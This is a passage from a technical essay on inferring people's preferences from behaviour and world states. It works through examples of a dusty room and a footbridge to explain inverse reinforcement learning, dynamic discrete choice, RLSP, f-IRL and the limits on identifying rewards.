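| Clean room, clean it | u − k | log 0.1 + g + H − H |
| Clean room, leave it | u | log 0.9 + g + H − H/2 |
| Dusty room, clean it | −k | log 0.3 + g + 0 − H |
| Dusty room, leave it | 0 | log 0.7 + g + 0 − 0 |

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives k = log 9 + H/2. Subtracting the third from the fourth gives k = log(7/3) + H. The two costs are the same, so

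H/2 = log 9 − log(7/3) = log(27/7) = 1.35.

Hence H = 2.70 and k = 2.20 + 1.35 = 3.55. Subtracting the fourth equation from the second gives

u = log(9/7) + H/2 = 0.25 + 1.35 = 1.60.

The resident prefers a clean room by 1.60, and cleaning costs 3.55. The preference has the opposite sign from the log-frequency estimate. The room is dusty most of the time because dust returns quickly and cleaning is a chore, and the log-frequency estimate attributes both facts to a taste for dust. (*Copying present outcomes or maximising a learned reward* covers what an AI would do with each estimate.)

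The calculation works because cleaning achieves twice as much in a dusty room as in a clean one. Without cleaning, a dusty room would certainly stay dusty, while a clean room would have only a 50% chance of becoming dusty. The cost of cleaning is the same in both cases, so the difference in how often the resident cleans shows how much a clean room matters to them.

Changing β rescales both values but not their ratio, so the cost of one cleaning equals the reward from 2.2 clean days for any β. The estimates also depend on the exact noise model. If the resident expected to choose perfectly from tomorrow on, the same records would give a reward of 1.35 for a clean day, with the cost still at 3.55.

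For the footbridge, the same algebra gives a sound bridge a reward 1.52 higher than a broken one, and a month's work lowers the reward by 0.73. Log frequency gives a difference of 1.10 between the bridges, so in this case both methods rank the sound bridge higher.

### The steps with real records

1. **Estimate the joint distribution.** Count the share of time spent in each state-action pair. One long record is enough in principle, as Alkır and colleagues note, if the process has a single long run.
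2. **Divide to get the policy.** In the room, 0.04/0.40 = 10% of clean days include cleaning. An action that never appears in the records has an estimated probability of zero, and the logarithm then makes its reward minus infinity. In practice the analyst has to smooth the counts or leave the action out.
3. **Learn the dynamics.** Count what happened after each action in each state. Cao and colleagues show that these counts converge to the true probabilities if every pair keeps recurring. Some pairs are rare: the resident cleans a clean room only about 15 times a year.
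4. **Choose the noise model and the form of the reward.** Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test for the form. It passes if no combination of the terms in the reward can imitate the deposit-like rewards described above. The test needs only the dynamics and any known limits on behaviour, so the analyst can run it before looking at what people did.
5. **Solve.** With two states this takes a few subtractions. In larger problems, a computer searches for the reward whose predicted behaviour best fits the records.
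6. **Check on held-out data.** Fit the model on part of the records and predict the actions in the rest.

Even in the room, the estimates need a fair amount of data. With known dynamics and one year of daily records, the standard errors would be about 0.36 for the value of a clean day and 0.57 for the cost of cleaning.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also derive a general guarantee for the discounted case. Suppose the reward combines ten features, each at most 1 in size, with weights that add up to at most 1. Their bound then requires about 19,000 independent demonstrations for 95% confidence that the recovered behaviour scores within 0.1 of the original. Many problems will need fewer than this worst-case figure, but a town's history provides only one demonstration.

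The last step doesn't test the assumed form of the reward. The model of the room has four equations and four unknowns (u, k, g and H), so it fits any pair of cleaning rates perfectly. Another year of records from the same room would match the fit even if the assumed form were wrong.

### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists have estimated rewards from sequences of choices since the 1980s, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they have converged on much the same mathematics. John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to sequences of choices in 1987.

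Economists instead explain the noise by assuming that people choose optimally but know things the observer doesn't. On a given day, the resident's reward for cleaning includes a hidden term, perhaps because guests are coming or the resident has a bad back. As in the slider experiments, a standard type of random term (here the type 1 extreme value distribution, independent from day to day) leads to exactly the Boltzmann probabilities.

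The two explanations lead to different judgements about the same resident. The recorded part of the reward averages 0.40 × 1.60 − 0.22 × 3.55 = −0.14 a day, and the entropy term adds 0.50, which brings g to 0.36. For an economist the 0.50 is a real benefit, because the resident cleans on days when cleaning is unusually easy or useful. If the noise consists of mistakes, nobody receives that benefit. The records don't show which explanation is right, and an AI designed to help would need to know whether the resident was making mistakes or acting for good reasons. I suspect most real behaviour includes some of each.

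Rust's estimation method, the *nested fixed point* algorithm, has two loops. The outer loop sets values for the parameters, such as u and k. The inner loop computes how someone with those preferences would behave, and the outer loop adjusts the parameters until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. This method uses the data efficiently, but the inner loop is slow because the number of operations in each of its steps grows with the cube of the number of states. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a town give about a million states, which means about 10^18 operations per step.

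In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut in which the analyst first estimates the choice probabilities and then calculates the reward from them. This works because choice probabilities directly determine differences in value, as in the footbridge example. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the analyst can solve one set of linear equations for each feature, plus one for the hidden terms, instead of repeating the inner loop. The dusty-room calculation is a small example, since it started from the cleaning rates and did not require working out the resident's best plan. However, errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the reward. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira later reduced this problem by alternating between the two steps, using each new estimate of the reward to improve the choice probabilities.

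Current methods are mostly designed for problems with too many states to list. Rawat and Rust describe several that represent values with neural networks, and others that learn directly from recorded transitions without estimating the dynamics. One method from 2026 avoids the inner loop and is reportedly up to three orders of magnitude faster. But methods that don't estimate the dynamics still assume that people's expectations match what happens. They also need many recorded transitions, and Rawat and Rust warn that sparse data give noisy and unreliable rewards.

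### Assumptions the analyst has to supply

Many of these methods get a unique answer by assuming that the reward of one action is known in every state. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", and the dusty room example shows why. If the analyst assumes that leaving the room alone has a reward of zero whether it is clean or dusty, the formula gives a cost of 1.95 for cleaning a clean room and 0.34 for cleaning a dusty one. This would mean that the resident doesn't mind dust and just finds a dusty room less of a chore to clean. This explanation fits the records exactly as well as the earlier one.

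A change in the environment could distinguish the two readings. Suppose a new air filter cuts the daily chance that a neglected clean room turns dusty from 50% to 10%. Someone who values a clean room at 1.60 would now clean a dusty one on 70% of days, because the result lasts longer. Someone with the second set of rewards would do so on only 20% of days. According to Rawat and Rust, structural models have passed tests of this kind. Models fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treated group's behaviour would change. Such a prediction is much better evidence for a model than a good fit to more of the same data.

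Limits on what people may do can also distort the estimate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider a choice between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. A Boltzmann-rational person takes the better action 88% of the time. If a rule limits that action to 75% of the time, the person takes it exactly 75% of the time, and an observer who doesn't know about the rule infers a reward difference of log 3, or about 1.10, instead of 2. Rationing medical appointments in a town would likewise make residents seem to care less about their health than they do.

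Mistaken beliefs cause similar errors. A resident who doesn't realise how long a room stays clean will rarely clean it, and anyone using the formula would mistake this for a preference. Rawat and Rust mention professional tennis players, whose serving strategies are not optimal. In one study, researchers explained this by the players' distorted beliefs about their chances of winning. They could infer these beliefs because players clearly want to win, but for a town we know neither the residents' beliefs nor their reward function.

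### From one resident to many people

The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) used it to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. They fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved a global measure of route quality by 16–24%.

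This is strong evidence that the methods can recover something useful from the behaviour of very large numbers of people. The case is favourable, though, because a road map shows which options each traveller had and where each turn leads, and a trip has a known destination. A town's housing or health records have none of these advantages.

Crowds add a further complication because people respond to one another. The method of Alkır and colleagues keeps the crowd at its observed distribution. This is enough to explain present behaviour, but predicting the effect of a new road also requires finding the crowd's new distribution. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, show that repeated calculation converges to a single answer if the dynamics do not depend too strongly on the crowd and individual choices are noisy enough. When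 these conditions fail, the same reward may be compatible with several long-run patterns, so planners who know what every driver wants might still be unable to predict which roads will be full.

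## Computing a reward from outcomes alone

Outcomes are easier to observe than actions. An aerial photograph of the town shows every house and road, but not the work of building them or the plans that residents gave up. The log-frequency estimate needs only outcomes, but it ignores the dynamics. Two other methods account for the dynamics. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP, 2019) starts from a single state of the world, and f-IRL (2020) starts from a distribution over states.

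### One state as evidence

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced RLSP, based on the premise that a robot usually arrives in a place that people have already arranged to suit themselves. In the paper's main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the shortest path. The vase is intact although Alice has been walking around the room for some time, so she has probably been avoiding it. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives the example of a house of cards. Visitors who have never seen one still know not to knock it down, because someone must have put a lot of effort into building it.

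Robohub contrasts an intact vase with a dusty one. Under most reward functions, Alice would have broken the vase sooner or later, so an intact vase is evidence that she cares about it. Dust settles under almost any reward function, so a dusty vase reveals very little about her preferences. This inference requires knowing that dust settles by itself. A robot that could tell dusty vases from clean ones but lacked this knowledge would infer that Alice had deliberately made hers dusty.

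RLSP turns this reasoning into a calculation. The reward of a state is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, and θ stands for the weights. Alice is Boltzmann-rational and plans over T steps. The probability of the observed state s₀ is then a sum over every past that ends in it:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ).

The probability of each past is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the probability of each of Alice's actions and of each resulting state. RLSP looks for the weights that make s₀ most probable.

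Suppose Alice crosses the room once a day for ten days, either around the vase or straight through it. She cares about nothing except possibly the vase, and each day that it is broken reduces her reward by w. Only a past with ten detours leaves the vase intact. If w is 0, she picks each route half of the time, and that past has a probability of 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. The probability rises to 43% if w is 1, 84% if w is 2, and 95% if w is 3.

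The probability keeps rising with w, so maximizing it would give an infinite penalty. In their tests, Shah and colleagues avoid such results with a prior, a bell curve that makes very large weights improbable in advance.

### The gradient

To find the best weights, RLSP starts from a guess and repeatedly moves in the direction that raises the probability of s₀ fastest. That direction is the gradient

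∇ log p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | s₀, θ) ∇ log p(past | θ).

The gradient is an average over all possible pasts, weighted by each past's probability given s₀ and the current guess at the reward function. When each action has only one possible result in a given state, the gradient for one past is each feature's total in that past minus the total expected under the current guess from the same starting state. When results depend on chance, a further term corrects for luck.

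In the example, the only past that fits has no broken days. With an initial guess of w = 0, the predicted number is 9.0 out of ten, because a random walker soon breaks the vase. The difference is −9.0, so the algorithm lowers the reward for a broken vase. This reduces the predicted number of broken days, which makes the next correction smaller. With many states and actions, the number of possible pasts becomes enormous, but in a small world RLSP can compute the sum without listing them by moving forward through the time steps and keeping running totals for each state.

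### Why the present looks best

The inferred reward is likely to be highest for the observed state, since RLSP assumes that Alice was pursuing that reward and ended up there. A robot that maximised it would often do nothing. If Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward won't favour tidying it, even though she may have bought the robot to do that. Shah and colleagues therefore add the inferred reward to a specified one that describes the task, with an adjustable relative weight. They also tried using the specified reward as the centre of the prior, which worked about equally well.

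The finite horizon makes this bias worse. In the model, Alice's plan ends when the robot arrives, so nothing she did can have been preparation for later. Suppose the robot arrives the day before she moves house and finds the living room full of packed boxes. Packing takes effort, so the robot infers that she likes having boxes in her living room. If her plan in the model continued past that day, the boxes could be a step towards something else. A long record would also help, because it would show that the boxes were there for only a few days in many years.

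### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, which are simple simulated rooms made of squares, and compared it with three baselines. The first followed only the specified reward. The second also penalised any change in the observed features. The third used relative reachability, which penalises actions that put states out of reach when doing nothing would have kept them reachable.

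| Method | Vase | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified reward only | fails | fails | fails | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Penalty for change | succeeds | fails | fails | partly | fails | succeeds |
| Relative reachability | succeeds | succeeds | fails | partly | fails | succeeds |
| RLSP | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

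In the toy train world, a train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for change breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. RLSP infers that the train should stay intact, but gives no weight to its position, which does not help explain the observed state.

The apple world has trees, a basket with two apples in it, and a specified reward of zero. RLSP infers that Alice wants apples in the basket, so the robot goes on harvesting. The two penalties can't produce this behaviour, since they only discourage changes to the environment.

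In the battery world, Alice has used one of two batteries to keep the train running. In the hard version, the specified reward doesn't mention the train. RLSP infers that she wants it to run, and the robot delivers the other battery. RLSP also infers that she dislikes batteries, because she would have behaved almost the same way whether she wanted to get rid of batteries or run the train. The two penalties treat using a battery as damage, so they succeed only in the easy version, and only if the penalty is small.

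RLSP breaks the far-away vase because the weight it infers for keeping that vase intact is close to zero. Alice's route went nowhere near the vase, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. This limitation matters for any AI with abilities that people lack. If the residents of a town never had the pumps to drain the lake above it, the full lake is only weak evidence that they want it full. RLSP also misses preferences that the world satisfies without anyone's effort, such as the wish for oxygen in the air (see *Existing harms, changing values and an AI that alters its own evidence*).

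In the tests above, the robot knew where Alice had started. Surprisingly, it avoided the far-away vase when it lacked this information and treated every starting point as equally likely. RLSP then also considered pasts in which her shortest route led through the vase, so the vase's survival became evidence about her preferences. The change also removed a spurious preference for carpets, which RLSP had inferred in the first vase world because most routes that fitted the evidence crossed them.

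The assumed length of the past, T, matters more. If T is too short, the state fits many goals and RLSP learns little. If T is too long, RLSP still infers what to avoid, since a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence that people avoid breaking it. But RLSP gets worse at inferring tasks, because someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps can't have much interest in apples. A town has no obvious value of T, because its streets may be centuries old and its shop windows a week old.

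### Simulating the past with neural networks

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to worlds with too many states to compute the sum exactly. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, samples plausible pasts by simulating backwards in time. It alternates between two neural networks, one that predicts which action led to the current state and one that predicts the state before that action. The algorithm then simulates forwards from the start of each sampled past, using a policy trained on the current reward. It raises the reward for features that are more common in the backward runs and lowers it for those more common in the forward runs.

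Lindner and colleagues kept the reward as a weighted sum of features. A neural network learned 30 features by compressing and reconstructing states, which came mostly from random movement. They couldn't use a neural network for the whole reward because one state contains so little information that the network might give that state a reward of 1 and every other state 0.

They tested Deep RLSP on simulated robots. For each task they trained a policy on the true reward, took 1, 10 or 50 states from its behaviour, and gave the algorithm only those. They compared it with AverageFeatures, which ignores dynamics and rewards similarity to the average observed state, and with GAIL, an imitation method that also sees actions. These are the average scores with ten states:

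| Task | Trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 47 | 159 | 813 |
| Hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

Each average covers only three runs, and the pendulum score probably reflects one perfect run and two failures. The hopper learned to hop but kept falling over, which explains the difference between its two scores.

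The good results of AverageFeatures complicate the case for RLSP. Like the log-frequency estimate, AverageFeatures treats whatever is observed as good without modeling how it came about, yet it came close to the true-reward policy on running backwards. In that task, however, a state includes the speed of every joint, so one snapshot of a running cheetah nearly specifies the task. AverageFeatures did much worse where interpreting the observed state required knowing the process that produced it. In the battery gridworld, for example, its inferred reward discouraged using up batteries.

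Deep RLSP also learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg from a single state, though not very steadily, and neither of the methods that ignored dynamics did nearly as well. It needed 50 states to reproduce a jumping gait well. Lindner and colleagues suspect this is because few behaviors would explain a balancing pose with slow joints, while a cheetah in mid-air could be doing many things.

Their results got worse when they simulated more than about ten steps into the past, because errors accumulated. When they replaced the simulator with a learned model of the dynamics, the policies worked in the model but not in the environment. When they optimised the reward learned from the balancing cheetah more strongly, the cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. An AI that maximises an inferred reward optimises strongly by design (see *Copying present outcomes or maximising a learned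 reward*).

### From snapshots to a distribution

There is a close connection between RLSP's likelihood and long-run shares. If people have followed an unchanging policy for long enough, the probability of finding the world in state s is the stationary share μ_θ(s) that reward θ would produce. Suppose an observer takes many snapshots over the years and finds each state with frequency μ(s). The average log-likelihood is then

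Σ μ(s) log μ_θ(s),

and the reward that makes this highest also makes

Σ μ(s) log [μ(s) / μ_θ(s)]

as small as possible. This second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only if the two are identical.

The algorithm in *f-IRL* works directly on such a divergence, using average state frequencies over runs of a fixed length instead of truly long-run ones. It can also use other members of the family of f-divergences,

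D = Σ μ_θ(s) f(μ(s) / μ_θ(s)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The KL divergence corresponds to f(u) = u log u. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) shows that with this choice, f-IRL essentially maximises the likelihood of the expert's demonstrations.

The main theoretical result is an exact gradient for the divergence:

∇D = (1/αT) cov( Σ h(μ(sₜ) / μ_θ(sₜ)), Σ ∇r_θ(sₜ) ).

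Both sums are over the T states in one run of the learner, and the covariance is across runs. The weight on randomness in the learner's policy is α, and h(u) = f(u) − u f′(u), which equals −u for the KL divergence. In that case, a run scores higher the more time it spends in states the learner visits too rarely. The algorithm compares runs and raises the reward for whatever is more common in high-scoring ones.

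In the footbridge example, the target is 75% sound months. If the learner keeps the bridge sound only half of the time, a sound month adds 0.75/0.50 = 1.5 to a run's score and a broken one adds 0.25/0.50 = 0.5. Runs with more sound months score higher, so the reward for a sound bridge rises. Once the learner reaches 75%, every month adds 1, so all runs have the same score and the covariance is zero.

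The gradient is computed over whole runs because a reward in one state also changes how often the learner visits the states on the way there. In one experiment, a point started in the bottom left corner of a square room, and the target was to spend equal time everywhere. f-IRL learned a reward that increases with distance from the start, whereas the log-frequency estimate would give every spot the same reward. The reward has to increase because the point would otherwise visit distant spots less often than near ones.

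f-IRL also learned policies for four simulated walking and running robots. With one expert demonstration and the KL divergence, these policies achieved 82% to 94% of the expert's score. Directly copying the expert's actions achieved almost none of it. Policies trained from scratch on the learned rewards did about as well as f-IRL's own policies, averaging 82% to 102% of the expert's score.

In another test, f-IRL learned a reward from a four-legged robot, and the researchers then disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on the learned reward scored 141, while a policy that GAIL had learned on the intact robot scored −30. This supports the argument that a reward carries over to new circumstances better than imitation does. But a policy trained on the true reward scored 316, and an older IRL method did as well as f-IRL.

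The walking tests are weaker evidence for the long-run proposal than the scores suggest, because the researchers mixed the expert's complete runs into the gradient to speed up learning. They used a distribution alone as the target only in simpler tasks, such as moving the tip of a robotic arm.

### What the methods need to know

| | RLSP | Deep RLSP | f-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | one state | 1 to 50 states | a distribution, or samples of an expert's states |
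| Dynamics | all transition probabilities | a simulator and learned backward models | an environment to practise in |
| Features | chosen by hand | learned by a network | no list needed, as a network scores the state |

The newer methods need less prior knowledge, but both still need an environment in which to try out behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, calls access to the dynamics "essential" for matching distributions. Nobody has a simulator of a town that could show what residents would do under a different reward. People also still make some choices about the features. For the robotic arm, the researchers defined the target over the position of the fingertip, so they decided in advance that only this position mattered.

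All three methods also assign rewards to states and none to actions, so they can't account for the effort an action takes. To see the effect in the dusty room, suppose an observer knows the dynamics and the Boltzmann model but sees only that the room is dusty on 60% of days. If cleaning took no effort and the resident didn't care about dust, they would clean on half of all days, and the room would be dusty only a third of the time. With rewards only on states, the observer can explain the 60% only if the reward for a clean room is 0.82 lower than for a dusty one. The log-frequency estimate put it 0.41 lower, and the estimate that used action records put it 1.60 higher.

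So correcting for the dynamics but not for effort makes the estimate worse here. An observer with the action records would see the mistake, because the state-only reward predicts cleaning on 35% of clean days and 22% of dusty ones, while the resident cleans on 10% and 30%. An observer who already knew that the effort penalty for cleaning is 3.55 could recover the correct value of 1.60 from the 60% figure alone. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so an observer can't infer from its state how clean he would like it to be.

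f-IRL comes with a proof that it can recover the true reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, and that the learned reward reproduces the true differences in value between actions. The first assumption fails for anyone who finds cleaning a chore, and a match between state frequencies doesn't guarantee the second. For a town there is the further difficulty that many people with different aims produce one state together (see *Whether a society has an objective to infer*).

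### Later work

RLSP and f-IRL are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers have developed both ideas further. Some successors to f-IRL still match the expert's behaviour but no longer learn a reward. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) adjusts a policy directly until its expected features match the expert's. The method needs no record of the expert's actions and can learn from a single demonstration. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. It minimises an f-divergence between state distributions without learning a reward. Because these methods produce no reward, the long-run proposal could use them for an AI that matches the human distribution, but not for one that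 maximises a reward.

Work on inferring people's wishes from a scene has moved towards language models, which can draw on general knowledge about people instead of simulating the past. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 people arrange household objects on shelves and in fridges. Their system used a person's earlier arrangements and a partly filled space to predict where the remaining objects should go. Without training on these data, it matched the person's own placement 59% of the time, compared with 23% to 37% for the methods that didn't use a language model. However, stray objects misled it. It could treat a mug left in the fridge by accident as a preference, because it doesn't account for how the mug got there.

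Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested whether AI agents notice requirements that users don't state but that the agents could discover from their surroundings. For example, an agent asked to delete old documents to free up space shouldn't delete files that have no backup. The best of 16 models from early 2026 met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. This figure understates how well the models would do in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

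*Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) separates inferring a preference from acting on it. The strongest models planned some kinds of household task almost without error when given the preference, but did much worse when they had to infer it from a few demonstrations. Having the model state the preference in words before acting recovered much of the loss, and preferences stated this way also carried over to unfamiliar rooms. I think another advantage of using words is that a resident can read "keeps fragile things off the floor" and correct it, which is hardly possible with 30 weights on features a network has learned.

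## What long-run observations cannot settle

More records would make the estimates in the last two sections more precise, but four gaps would remain even if the AI knew the exact long-run share of every state-action pair and the exact dynamics. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Situations that nobody reaches leave no evidence. Behaviour alone doesn't show which choices were mistakes. And things people do only as a means to something else can look like things they want for their own sake.

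### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person does not determine the value of any state. For any policy that uses each action some of the time, and any choice of values for the states, exactly one reward function produces both. With n states and k actions, a reward function has nk numbers. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent probabilities per state, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so n numbers remain undetermined.

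The footbridge has four rewards and two independent probabilities, which leaves two free numbers. One only sets the zero point. The other is H, the relative value of a sound bridge. The earlier calculation found H = 4.58 by assuming that work costs the same in both states. Without that assumption, H = 0 is just as good:

| State and action | Chore reward (H = 4.58) | Hobby reward (H = 0) |
|---|---|---|
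| Sound, work on it | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Sound, leave it | 1.52 | 0.69 |
| Broken, work on it | −0.73 | 1.10 |
| Broken, leave it | 0 | 0 |

With the chore reward, the residents want a sound bridge and dislike repairing it. With the hobby reward, they enjoy repairing a broken bridge and like having a broken one as much as a sound one. Both rewards predict exactly what the residents do.

The two rewards also rank plans that nobody follows in the same order. Under both, the best plan for this bridge is to repair it whenever it breaks and never maintain it, which earns 0.82 a month. Apart from a constant, the rewards differ only by gains and losses that cancel in the long run, like those in the dusty room. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls such a difference *potential shaping*. The paper concludes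 that the ambiguity in most kinds of data does no harm if an AI only has to find the best policy in the environment where it learned.

The difference between the two rewards matters when the AI can do something new. Suppose it could replace the bridge, at no cost, with one that never breaks. Under the chore reward, the new bridge would earn 1.52 a month, so the AI would build it. Under the hobby reward, it would earn 0.69, less than the present 0.82, because the residents would have nothing left to repair, so the AI would not build it.

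Observing people in a second environment can resolve this ambiguity, as with the air filter in the dusty room. If a flood washed away the foundations, so that work could never restore the bridge, residents with the chore reward would work on the ruin in 32% of months, and those with the hobby reward in 75%. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if they differ in the right way. Whenever adjusting the state values in each environment changes the implied reward by the same amounts in both, the adjustment in at least one environment must add the same constant to every state's value. A neighbouring town with the same bridge and the same weather would therefore add no information. If the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the inferred reward.

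The theorem also applies to people with the same reward who differ in how much they discount the future. Both versions assume that the reward is the same in the two cases, which is hard to check. For example, people who have lived through a flood may feel differently about bridges. As a partial safeguard, if no single reward fits both sets of records, the analyst knows that some assumption is wrong.

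Skalse and colleagues are more pessimistic because they let the reward depend on what happens after the action. Leaving a sound bridge alone has a chore reward of 1.52, and the bridge then breaks 18% of the time. The residents might get 1.52 whether or not it breaks, or they might get 5 when it breaks and 0.75 when it holds. The second case also averages about 1.52, because 0.18 × 5 + 0.82 × 0.75 ≈ 1.52. If the bridge aged and began to break half the time, the expected reward would stay at 1.52 in the first case and rise to 2.88 in the second.

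They prove that this freedom has no limit. For any action whose outcome probabilities have changed, and any expected reward one chooses, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. This is a worst case, because a learning algorithm need not pick such a strange reward function. The freedom also disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, as Cao and colleagues assume. So the guarantee from two environments depends on an assumption about the form of the reward that the behaviour can't justify.

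Skalse and colleagues show that combining two kinds of data narrows the range of possible rewards whenever each rules out some rewards that the other allows. But in a single environment, most of the kinds they study leave similar ambiguities about the reward, and they too suggest collecting data from several environments.

### Situations that nobody reaches

Cao and colleagues point out that an observer learns nothing about rewards in states that people can't reach. Skalse and colleagues likewise prove that, for Boltzmann-rational behaviour, rewards for unreachable transitions can take any value.

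When people could do something but never do, long-run observations show only the least bad it could be for them. Suppose the residents could always have sold their bridge for scrap, but in thirty years they never have. The bridge was sound in about 270 of those months. If the residents choose independently each month, the probability that they sell a sound bridge in a given month is below about 1.1%, with 95% confidence. They work on a sound bridge 50% of the time, so according to the Boltzmann model, selling it is at least 3.8 units worse than a month's work. The difference could be 4 units or 4,000. An AI deciding whether to accept an offer worth 50 units would need to know whether the difference is larger than that.

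With endless records this uncertainty would disappear, because Boltzmann-rational people eventually do everything they can do. But even endless records would not show how people value things that become possible only through the AI. Skalse and colleagues note that if the old and new environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward will mostly reflect the built-in tendencies of the learning algorithm. These tendencies vary a lot, and they are not learned from the residents. The log-frequency estimate gives minus infinity to a state that has never occurred, so an AI using it would avoid anything new. A prior centred on zero, like the one in RLSP, would make the AI indifferent to a new feature of the world.

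### Preferences and mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the noise model is known. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

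Consider a resident who never goes to the dentist. At least three readings fit:

- **Fully rational.** The reward is 1 for whatever the resident does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. The resident wants to stay away.
- **Anti-rational.** The reward is −1 for whatever the resident does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. The resident wants to go and always does the opposite.
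- **Indifferent.** The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is. The resident wants nothing.

A helpful AI would cancel the appointment in the first case, insist on it in the second, and have no reason to do anything in the third. Unlike the ambiguity between chore and hobby, this one can't be resolved by observing the resident in other environments, because each reading can be made to fit whatever the resident does there. Mindermann and Armstrong also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy the AI follows, there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half of the largest shortfall possible.

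Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Running a planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
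2. A few extra lines of code turn that program into any of the three readings above. All three are therefore close to the shortest possible.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward, and making the planner reverse it back, gives a pair that fits equally well and is hardly longer. A sensible reading and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that a sensible reading is probably longer than the three degenerate ones, because it has to specify how far each choice departs from what the person wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to state the size of this effect for every product and every person. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time, so the behaviour can't contain them. They offer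 this last step as a conjecture.

The argument's assumption that a few extra lines of code are negligible is open to question. Under a standard simplicity prior, each additional bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten more bits would make the sign-reversed reading about a thousand times less likely. However, program length depends on the programming language, and changing the language can easily shift it by more than ten bits. Real preferences and biases do produce the behaviour, so the shortest program that reproduces it may well include them. The sensible reading would then be roughly as short as the degenerate ones, but that would still be a weak basis for deciding whether people want to go to the dentist.

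Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an AI needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely, or about what roughly rational behaviour looks like. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes.

Boltzmann-rationality is a strong assumption of this kind. In its usual form, it implies that whatever people do most often in a state is the best thing to do there. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Skalse and Abate that the assumption identifies the best policies only if people take the best actions most often. If most residents skip the dentist, an AI that makes this assumption will conclude that skipping is better for them.

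This limits how much the AI can improve on people. Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* on Arbital, and Shah, in his essays, both argue that doing better than people requires a model of their mistakes. A Boltzmann-based AI with the same options as the residents could do better than them only by always doing what they already do most of the time.

A wrong model of mistakes can also make an observer confident in a false conclusion. Suppose a household has a year to claim an insulation grant and sends in the form in the twelfth month. An observer who allows only for random mistakes would estimate the monthly probability of claiming at 1/12, and infer that claiming is log 11, or about 2.4 units, worse than waiting. Under a model that includes procrastination, the household could have wanted the grant all along and delayed because it hates forms.

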